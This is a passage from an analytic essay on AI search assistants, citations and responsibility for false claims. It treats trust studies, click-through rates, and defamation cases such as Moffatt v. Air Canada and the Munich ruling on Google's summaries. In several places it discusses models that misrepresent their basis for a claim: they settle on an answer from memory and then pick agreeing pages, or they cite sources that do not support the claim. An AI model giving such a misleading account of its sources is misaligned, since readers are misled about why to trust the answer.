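Even an agent with all four marks might lack the questioning attitude that, on Friedman's account, inquirers have. Loosely speaking, inquirers want to know the answer. *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* argues that creativity requires curiosity, understood as a motivation to pursue goods such as knowledge, and that current AI models lack it. If inquiry requires the same motivation and the models lack it, they do not inquire, even when they search well.

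The opposing view defines inquiry by what a system does. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, call a system an epistemic agent if it can pursue goals such as knowledge without sustained human input, and if its actions shape what people can know. They set aside whether it has justified beliefs, because its effect on people and other systems is what matters for ethics and safety. That is a good reason to study these systems, but it doesn't show that they inquire. A program that ran a fixed list of searches every night and published the results might also qualify as an epistemic agent.

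Human cases count against the view that inquiry requires much curiosity. An archivist who looks up a bridge for a paying client may find the subject dull and have no stake in the answer, yet she is plainly inquiring. A defender of the requirement can reply that she still wants the answer in order to do her job, but that wanting consists largely in how she works on the question. She keeps looking while it is open, changes her approach when a source fails, and stops when she has an answer or good reason to think there isn't one. Friedman's "loosely speaking" leaves room for this reading, because she does not treat curiosity as literally a desire to be in a certain state of knowledge.

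The right pattern of behaviour therefore seems to be enough, provided it depends on the state of the question. The program with the fixed list does not meet this condition, and neither did most of the agents in Zhang and colleagues' test, because their verdicts on the evidence had so little effect on when they stopped. The Claude models that checked a user's wrong suggestion without being misled came closer to meeting it, at least on short invented documents.

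Curiosity also leads people to pursue questions that nobody gave them. An archivist looking for the bridge's opening date might notice that the toll ledger has no entries for three months in 1933 and try to find out why. A research agent could do this too, and its record would show it. The tests described here do not measure this behavior, because somebody else supplied the question in each of them.

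## What a citation gives the reader

On the pointer view, a citation is mainly useful for showing the reader where to find evidence. Someone who only wants to know when Varrow Bridge opened may not care whether the assistant inquired, asserted anything or had a basis for its answer, because she can open the link. Once she has read the page, she no longer has to rely on the model. In the newsletter essay *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, tairc defends a version of this view, arguing that the real safety advantage of retrieval is that people can inspect the sources.

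The view is most attractive in the memory case, where the model would have answered 1932 without the history society's page, and the page adds nothing to the model's claim. But a reader who opens the page gets the same evidence for 1932 as she would if the model had copied the year from it.

Both sides of the dispute over whether retrieval supplies evidence or relays testimony are partly right. Retrieval does deliver real evidence to the reader, though the model's own claim may be no better supported. That evidence comes from the society, as the relay side says. But an assistant that links to its source lets the reader check it, whereas the paperboy who passed on Betty's message gave the constable no way to question her.

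How much the pointer is worth depends on whether the reader follows it and whether she can judge what she finds.

### A reader who opens the page

A reader who opens the society's page may find that it gives 1932, gives "probably 1932", or doesn't mention the opening. In the last case, checking the bad citation takes her a minute and gives her reason to doubt the answer. It also seems not to matter to her whether the model used the page, since she is now relying on the page itself.

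That is too quick, because the way the model chose the page affects what the page is worth. Suppose the model settles on 1932 from memory and then looks for a page that agrees. The page it finds is genuine and supports the claim. Suppose also that there are many independent pages about the bridge, each of which gives 1932 with probability 0.9 if that year is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. A page chosen without regard to its date then has a likelihood ratio of 9. But if the model was prepared to go through $n$ pages to find one that gives 1932, the ratio is

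$$\frac{1-(1-0.9)^n}{1-(1-0.1)^n}$$

This is 9 when $n$ is 1, about 1.5 when $n$ is 10, and about 1.1 when $n$ is 20. With twenty pages to choose from, the model would probably have found one that gives 1932 even if the bridge had opened in 1934. Extra links help less than they appear to. Three pages that all give 1932 would multiply the odds by 729 if the model chose them without regard to the opening date they give, but by only about 3 if it went through twenty pages to find them.

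Reading the linked page more carefully does not fix this, because the missing evidence is on pages the model passed over. The reader would have to run her own search, with a query that doesn't mention 1932, or the system would have to show her what else it found. The pointer view therefore needs a correction, because post-rationalization can harm even a reader who checks. A model that searches for agreement gives her a less fair sample of the evidence than one that searches with an open question and follows what it finds.

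There is little evidence of how often AI systems pick pages to suit an answer they already have. In a 2026 evaluation by NHS Knowledge and Library Services, which runs libraries for English health staff, 13 testers compared Google's AI summaries with its ordinary search results. The summaries were usually accurate, but they sometimes left out other perspectives, and some of the cited sources seemed to have contributed nothing. The summaries also could not draw on clinical evidence behind paywalls, which biases the selection of sources in a different way. The testers saw only the finished summaries, so they could not tell whether the system had chosen pages to fit its answer.

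### How many readers open the sources

People rarely follow the links in Google's AI summaries. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced a summary, and only 1% of visits to results pages with a summary led to a click on a source it cited.

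The true rate may have been a little higher. The researchers re-ran the searches in April to see what each page had contained, so they would have missed clicks on sources Google had since replaced. They also counted only the first three sources. The data are old for such a fast-changing product. By February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read these summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026).

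People report checking much more often than that. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025) surveyed people in six countries. Of those who see AI search answers, a third said they consistently click through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Even if that third followed a link only one time in three, and nobody else ever did, the overall rate would be 11%. The two studies cover different people, but a gap this large suggests many people overestimate how often they check.

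The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 4% of all respondents to a 2026 survey of 27 markets said they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* gives the chatbot figure from the same survey as 42%, counting only people who use chatbots for news. The two chatbot figures are consistent if about a tenth of respondents use chatbots for news.

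### Whether the chance to check is enough

Most readers don't open the links they are given. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) suggests that being able to check a response makes it more trustworthy, whether or not the user checks it. This may well describe how people feel, but being able to check an answer is a good reason to believe it only if other people do some checking.

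The argument would be that a link exposes the system to being caught. If enough readers open the sources, notice when a page doesn't support the sentence, and report it to someone who fixes the problem, bad citations will become rare, and a reader who never checks can benefit from the work of those who do. (If every reader reasons this way, nobody checks.)

Readers are much more likely to get a bad citation corrected in a published article than in an assistant's answer. Suppose 1% of readers open a source, half of them notice that it doesn't support the claim, and a tenth of those report it, which makes one report for every 2,000 readers. An article with 10,000 readers would get about five reports, and probably a correction. But an assistant writes a new answer for each user. When the NHS testers repeated a question word for word, the level of detail and the sources changed. A bad citation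 in such an answer may have only one reader, who at the same rates has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting it.

Checks can still benefit other users if somebody collects the results. If an auditor samples a system's citations and finds that 95% support the claims they are attached to, a user who has never opened one has a good reason to trust the next. That reason comes from the auditor's checks, and the user's ability to check adds nothing to it. It would be just as good if the system had shown its links only to the auditor.

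The largest recent audit of AI answers about news gave readers little reason to trust their sourcing. Journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. The EBU and BBC report that 31% of the answers had a significant problem with sourcing. The rate was 72% for Google's Gemini and below 25% for every other assistant. Developers have since replaced the models, so the results are out of date.

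### Citations and trust

Readers tend to trust an answer more when it has citations, even if they don't open them. Ding and colleagues tested this with 303 people, who each asked ten questions of their own choosing.

1. GPT-4 answered each question in at most three sentences, without retrieving anything.
2. Depending on the group, the participant saw no citations, one or five.
3. To find the citations, software searched Google for the text of the answer and took the top results. Some participants instead received random citations, taken from other people's questions.
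4. The participant rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 10.

Even the relevant citations were therefore pages that the model had never used.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Ding and colleagues also report that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their analysis, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. The standard error, estimated roughly from the spread of the ratings, is 0.11 and would be larger if it accounted for each person giving ten ratings, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

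The experiment recorded whether participants held the mouse over a citation number, which showed them the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, and they tended to rate those answers lower. The essay by tairc is imprecise in saying that participants who "opened and examined" the citations reported less trust. Participants may have rated these answers lower because people check what they already doubt, as Ding and colleagues interpret it. Looking at a random address did not detectably lower a participant's trust in later answers.

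A larger experiment gives better evidence that bad links raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults AI search answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding reference links increased trust, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or were broken or invented. When Li and Aral analysed the nine subjects separately, the increase was clear for only three.

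Their participants also clicked more when they trusted the answers more, although they spent less time on them. One would expect the opposite if people mainly checked out of suspicion. Hovering over a number is a different action from clicking on a link, and people also click because a subject interests them, so a high click rate does not prove careful checking.

Readers who do not follow links base their trust on the presence of a link, which good and bad citations share. If a system attaches links to false claims as often as to true ones, the presence of a link has a likelihood ratio of 1, and readers who trust a claim more because it has a link are making a mistake.

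### A reader who cannot judge the source

Suppose an assistant answers a question about lorries crossing a bridge and links to an engineer's report on the bridge's north pier. A reader with no training in engineering can open the report and confirm that it calls a crack in the pier dangerous, which shows her that the claim is attributable. She can't tell whether the engineer measured the crack properly, so she has to rely on general clues, such as who published the report, to decide how far to believe the claim.

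Looking up a claim can make a reader more likely to believe it even when it is false. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites five earlier experiments in which searching online about false or misleading news articles made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, which depended more on their prior trust in chatbots than on the answers. Consulting another AI system predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not. Participants chose when to search, so they may have searched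 most when they were least sure, which would hide some of the benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a reader who opens pages will end up with the right answer.

A reader who can't evaluate a source herself can still pass the citation to someone who can. An engineer can examine the measurements in a cited source, just as a doctor can assess a paper that a patient brings in. Without a source, the engineer could examine only the claim. The citation is of little use to a reader who can't evaluate the source and has to decide alone.

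### When fewer people read the sources

A group may lose something when its members stop examining sources, even if each still gets accurate answers. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) distinguishes understanding why a claim is true from merely getting it from a reliable source, and argues that only the first produces knowledge. Reliable answers from models reduce the incentive to seek that understanding, so a society that depends on them will gradually produce less knowledge.

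The claim about knowledge is too strong, because a traveller who asks a stranger the way to his hotel can come to know the way without understanding the street plan. But the worry about the group doesn't depend on that claim. Somebody has to understand the evidence well enough to notice when the usual sources are wrong, and a group with fewer such people will find its mistakes more slowly.

Ozturkcan (2026) argues in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures* that links let readers trace a claim to an identifiable source, which spreads the work of holding authors to account across all readers. Ozturkcan is criticizing systems that answer without prominently showing their sources, so the criticism doesn't directly apply to answers with clear citations. But links do little to hold authors to account if hardly anyone follows them.

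One reply is that readers rarely checked footnotes either, and scholarship survived. Even on search pages without an AI summary, people clicked on a result in only 15% of visits in the data from Chapekis and colleagues. Footnotes didn't need many checkers, because all the readers of a book share the same text, and one hostile reviewer who looks up the references can warn the rest.

That defence is weaker when each answer has only one reader. The comparison with footnotes also overlooks why people clicked on search results, which was usually to read a source for the first time rather than to check a claim they had already read. On pages with a summary, 8% of visits led to a click on an ordinary result, compared with 15% on pages without one. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for the type of query, though their study cannot show that the summaries caused it.

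Fewer visits could also make the sources worse, because visitors sometimes report errors. Suppose the history society's page gets 2,000 visits a year and one visitor in 1,000 writes in about a mistyped date. The mistake will last about six months on average. If the page loses half its visitors to AI summaries, the mistake will last about a year, and assistants can keep citing the wrong date until it is fixed.

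## Who is responsible for a claim made from a cited source

A person can lose her job over a false claim about her, whereas a wrong opening date for Varrow Bridge does little harm. Suppose the search assistant on a recruitment agency's website tells a user that Dana Orrell, a fictional engineer who once inspected the bridge, took bribes, and it links to a local newspaper. Orrell never took a bribe, and she wants somebody to withdraw the claim and perhaps pay for the damage.

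Someone who wants to know who is responsible for a false claim could turn to the newspaper that published the cited page, the company that built the model, the agency that deployed it, or the user who repeated the claim to a colleague. Any of them might blame another, or the model itself.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings.

- Someone is causally responsible for a claim if what they did helped to bring it about.
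- Someone is answerable for a claim if other people can fairly ask them to defend it or take it back.
- Someone is to blame for a claim if they did wrong in making or spreading it, usually because they knew better or should have.
- Someone is legally liable for a claim if a court can order them to stop making it, correct it or pay for the harm.

A company that rents out servers helps cause every claim the assistant makes, but Orrell can't reasonably ask it to defend those claims. A careful journalist who trusts a skilful forgery has to answer for her story and retract it, though she may deserve no blame. Courts can also order someone to stop spreading a claim without finding them at fault.

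The model helps cause the claim, however the mistake arose. It can answer a challenge up to a point, by citing the newspaper or withdrawing the accusation, but only one user sees the withdrawal, and the model may repeat the accusation against Orrell in the next conversation. Blaming the model makes little sense if, as Butlin and Viebahn argue, nobody can sanction it. Orrell also cannot sue it, because the law does not treat it as a person. If a company says the model is responsible, Orrell therefore has nobody to hold to account.

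The company's better reply is that none of its staff had heard of Orrell or could have predicted the sentence about her, but they could have predicted the error rate. If a system answers ten million questions about people each day and pins a serious accusation on the wrong person once in every 100,000 answers, it makes about 100 false accusations a day. Anyone who has measured the rate can predict roughly how many people the system will falsely accuse, even without knowing who they will be. The company can deserve blame for releasing a system with that rate, or for never measuring it.

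### Passing the buck

When people are challenged on something they have read and repeated, a standard defence is to refer the challenger to the source, which the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls passing the epistemic buck. Suppose you tell a friend that a bridge opened in 1932 because you read it in a history society's account. If the friend challenges the date, you can give your own reasons for trusting the society. When those run out, you can refer the friend to the society, which then has to defend the date. This is reasonable because the society told its readers the date and so invited them to rely on it. Someone who watched the bridge open has nobody to refer the friend to. Someone who read a thermometer is in much the same position, because a thermometer can't give reasons.

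If a search assistant is more like a thermometer than a person, a user who repeats its answer can't pass responsibility for the claim to it. If the assistant cites a newspaper, she can pass responsibility to the newspaper, where an editor can respond. But she can do this safely only if she knows what the cited page contains, and most readers never open it.

Citing a source is no defence if the source does not make the claim. A newspaper has no duty to defend an accusation it never published, so whoever misreported the newspaper is still responsible for the accusation.

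A citation only partly shifts responsibility to the source when the source makes the claim but the model did not use it. Suppose the model accused Orrell from memory and then found a newspaper article that made the same accusation. The newspaper can still answer whether the accusation is true, but it can't explain why the system made it. The system would have accused her without the article, so the article does not excuse the company that designed it to work this way.

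The defence also fails in part when the source was a poor choice. If the assistant based an accusation on an anonymous forum post, the person who wrote the post is responsible for the accusation, but the company is responsible for a system that treats such a post as good enough. The more harm a mistake would do, the better the source must be. A forum post might be enough to support a claim about the colour of a bridge's railings, but it isn't enough to support an accusation of bribery.

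### Three false claims about an engineer

The assistant's sentence, "Dana Orrell took bribes", could have come about in quite different ways.

1. The newspaper confused Orrell with someone else and reported that she took bribes. The assistant repeated the report accurately.
2. The newspaper correctly reported that Orrell exposed a colleague who took bribes. The assistant got this backwards.
3. A county web page correctly lists Orrell as the county's bridge inspector until 2018. The newspaper correctly reported that the county's bridge inspector took bribes in 2021, when somebody else had the job. The assistant joined the two.

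The table shows what each party has to answer for and when it may deserve blame.

| Party | False source, accurately reported | True source, misreported | Two true sources joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper or county | Answers for the accusation, and is to blame if it was careless | Nothing to answer for | Nothing to answer for |
| Company that built the model | Answers for how the system chooses sources and words accusations | Answers for the misreading | Answers for the faulty inference |
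| Agency that deployed it | To blame if it ignores Orrell's complaint | To blame if it did not test the assistant | To blame if it did not test for mistaken identity |
| User who repeats it | Can pass the buck to the newspaper | Can't pass the buck, and is to blame for not opening the link | Can't pass the buck, but has a better excuse |

When the newspaper is wrong, the company is also responsible for its assistant stating the accusation as fact, since "The newspaper reports that Orrell took bribes" would have been true. Blame can also grow over time. A company that trusted a reputable newspaper may have done nothing wrong until Orrell sent the company proof of the mistake, but it can't use that excuse if the assistant is still accusing her a month later.

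Errors made by joining two sources are the hardest to catch. A user who opens both links reads about an inspector named Orrell in one and an inspector who took bribes in the other, and may well assume, as the assistant did, that they are the same person. An automatic checker could make the same mistake. Comparing the dates reveals the error, but the user has to think of doing so. The agency has less excuse than the user, because it chose to use the assistant for recruitment, and confusing two people is a familiar danger in background checks.

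### Why libel law restricts buck-passing

A libel is, roughly, a published false statement that damages someone's reputation. Libel law mostly does not let you defend yourself by naming your source, though you often can in ordinary conversation. In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph*, an English case from 1964, Lord Devlin held that for libel "a hearsay statement is the same as a direct statement". Someone who writes "According to the newspaper, Orrell took bribes" must prove that she took them, not just that the newspaper reported it. American courts start from the same rule, known as the republication rule.

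The rule makes sense because Orrell can lose her job over a report of an accusation just as she can over the accusation itself. Under this rule, an assistant's sentence may be unlawful even if its cautious wording makes it true.

There are exceptions for newspapers, which can usually publish fair reports of what a witness said in court, and for bookshops, which are not normally liable for a libel in a book they had no reason to suspect. In the United States, a 1996 law known as Section 230 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. An assistant that copies the newspaper's sentence has a reasonable claim to this protection, but one that combines two pages into a new accusation has a much weaker claim, because neither the newspaper nor the county made that accusation. This argument is based on the wording of the law, and courts might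 not accept it.

### What courts have decided

The best-known case about a chatbot's false answer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), did not involve libel. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out refunds after travel. When he applied, the airline refused, citing that page.

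Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link, since he had no reason to think one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply, which ended the case. The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline gave no evidence of how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The case was also fairly easy because Air Canada owned both the chatbot and the linked page, and had no outside source to blame.

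The case is harder when the links lead to other people's pages. The most detailed ruling on this is Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), issued on 28 May, about Google's AI summaries. In January, someone searched for a German publisher's online shop together with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It connected the publisher to companies that the publisher said it had nothing to do with. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about another business, and the warning did not mention the publisher.

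Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that sensible users could see this from the links. The court disagreed because the summary evaluated the search results in its own words and order, with headings and advice that the linked pages did not contain. Most importantly, it included claims that appeared on none of those pages. The court accepted that users could check the links, but held that being able to disprove a statement does not normally remove liability for making it. It compared these users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, whom German courts already protect from misleading headlines. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

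The court also considered earlier German rulings that protect search engines. A search engine can't investigate every page it lists, so it generally has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. But Google could compare its summary with the source pages without contacting anyone. The court suggested that a duty to make this comparison might begin only when somebody complains. It did not have to decide that point, because the publisher had complained and Google had not made the comparison.

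The order forbids Google from asserting or disseminating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to the official German text, LG München I (2026), the rule behind the order does not depend on fault. The ruling therefore establishes Google's liability without deciding whether anyone there was to blame.

It is less clear how the court would treat a summary that accurately repeats a false page. Some of its reasoning would still apply, since such a summary also uses Google's own words and structure. But its main reason would not, and neither would its concern that victims would otherwise have no remedy. The publisher could not sue the linked websites because they had never made the claims, but it could have sued a newspaper that had falsely accused it.

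Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal the judgment. The company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" rather than how its summaries work in general.

A Berlin court applied different law and reached a result more favourable to AI search. According to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*, it held that AI search results about perfumes that imitate well-known brands did not infringe trademarks. Unfair-competition claims failed because the parties were not competitors. This doesn't contradict the Munich ruling, since a company can author a summary that breaks no trademark law.

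### Cases still undecided

American courts have not yet settled the equivalent question. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025, alleging that Google's summaries falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024, and that the government had never sued it. The complaint alleges that none of the cited pages supported the claim. According to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, one newspaper article did mention Wolf River, but not as a defendant. The summary may therefore have combined a true mention of the company with a true report about somebody else, though nobody has established this.

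The company estimates its losses at between $110 million and $210 million. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the company's case is stronger than earlier ones of this kind because it has evidence of lost business and does not appear to be a public figure. (Public figures in the United States have to show that the publisher knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was.) The courts have so far ruled only on procedure, so the allegations remain unproven. Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a 30-day deadline.

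In *Keene v. Google*, James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that a summary described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say so. If he is right, the summary misreported its source, and Google can't shift responsibility to Wikipedia. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that the false claims continued long after he had reported them. If he can prove that, Google will find it harder to describe the later claims as unforeseeable mistakes.

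Two other cases are at a similar stage. In July 2026 Google lost an early motion to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That ruling means only that Google has to defend itself. In Ontario, the musician Ashley MacIsaac is seeking C$1.5 million from Google, alleging that an AI summary confused him with a man who has the same surname and falsely attributed sexual offences to him, according to techhelp.ca. No court has tested his allegations. None of these American or Canadian suits against Google has yet established that a company is liable for an AI summary.

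### A proposed legal duty to aim at truth

Libel law protects reputations, so it doesn't cover a wrong date for a bridge or a slightly misleading account of a medical trial. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that such errors can do more damage over time than obvious fabrications. They use "careless speech" for plausible, helpful and confident answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. Each error may be too small to sue over, but together they could degrade what a society knows.

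Wachter and colleagues surveyed European law and found few duties to tell the truth, which mostly bind particular professions or public bodies. They propose a new duty to minimise careless speech, which would apply to providers of general-purpose language models and to commercial products built from them. Providers would have to align their models better with the truth through open, democratic processes and aim for a wider, more representative range of sources. As a legal starting point, they suggest a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Two years later, the Munich court considered the same ruling and thought that AI summaries went well beyond autocomplete because they give an answer instead of only suggesting a search.

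One objection is that no provider can guarantee that everything its system says is true. Wachter and colleagues concede that eliminating errors before release would require an exhaustive, widely accepted body of knowledge to check against, which nobody has. A workable duty would therefore have to cover how a provider builds and tests its system, rather than penalize every false sentence.

It is also unclear who would decide what is true. A regulator with that power could misuse it, especially on political questions, and an open process can still reach a wrong answer. The duty's two aims can also conflict. A wider range of sources helps when experts disagree but could encourage false balance, as in some of Google's summaries about 15-minute cities.

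Companies might also optimise for whatever the regulator measured, such as citation accuracy, which doesn't show whether the cited pages are true. If the regulator counted only false statements, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse difficult questions.

These reasons justify limiting the duty to a modest one, but not removing it. A provider could be required to measure how often its system misreports its sources, check serious accusations against the cited pages before showing them, and correct errors that people report. None of this requires an official list of truths, and the Munich court thought comparison with sources was entirely feasible. Such a duty would catch the assistant that described Orrell, a whistleblower, as a criminal, and with careful checking it might catch the one that confused two inspectors. It would not address a false newspaper article until somebody complained.

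### Tracing a false answer to its source

An investigator has to find out how a false claim arose before deciding who should answer for it. Reading the cited pages is often enough to tell whether the source was false or the assistant misreported it. If the pages don't explain the claim, the investigator can run the system again with one document deleted or edited, as in the experiments on citation faithfulness. If the claim persists with every document removed, it could have come from the model's memory, and the system's builder then has more to answer for than any publisher.

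Attribution tools measure how much a source contributed to a claim, but a source can contribute to a false claim without being at fault. Suppose the county's page and the newspaper's are both true, but a model given both falsely claims "Orrell took bribes." It gives that claim a probability of 0.9 when it has both pages and 0.02 when either is missing, so deleting either page lowers the log probability by log(0.9/0.02), about 3.8. A newspaper that had falsely accused Orrell could get the same score. Deletion can also miss a false article that appears twice in the input, because deleting one copy leaves the other.

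Which component of a system is held responsible for an error also depends on the rule used to trace it. The study that traced errors in Nvidia's AI-Q attributed most of them to the orchestrator, which ran on an OpenAI model, rather than the researcher, which ran on an Nvidia model. This was partly because the study assigned each error to the last component that made a mistake. Assigning the same errors to the first component that made a mistake could shift responsibility from one company to the other.

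Someone has to set a standard of care before a trace can show whether a company met it. The trace cannot show whether a source was a reasonable choice, how much testing the company owed the public, or who should pay, because those are questions about the standard itself.

A trace also needs records that the injured person seldom has. The Munich publishers used emailed copies and a printout to prove what the summaries had contained, and by then Google said the text no longer appeared. Someone in Orrell's position can save the answer and the pages it links to, but even a perfect tracing tool would also need the rest of the retrieved text, the model version and the intermediate steps, which only the companies can save.
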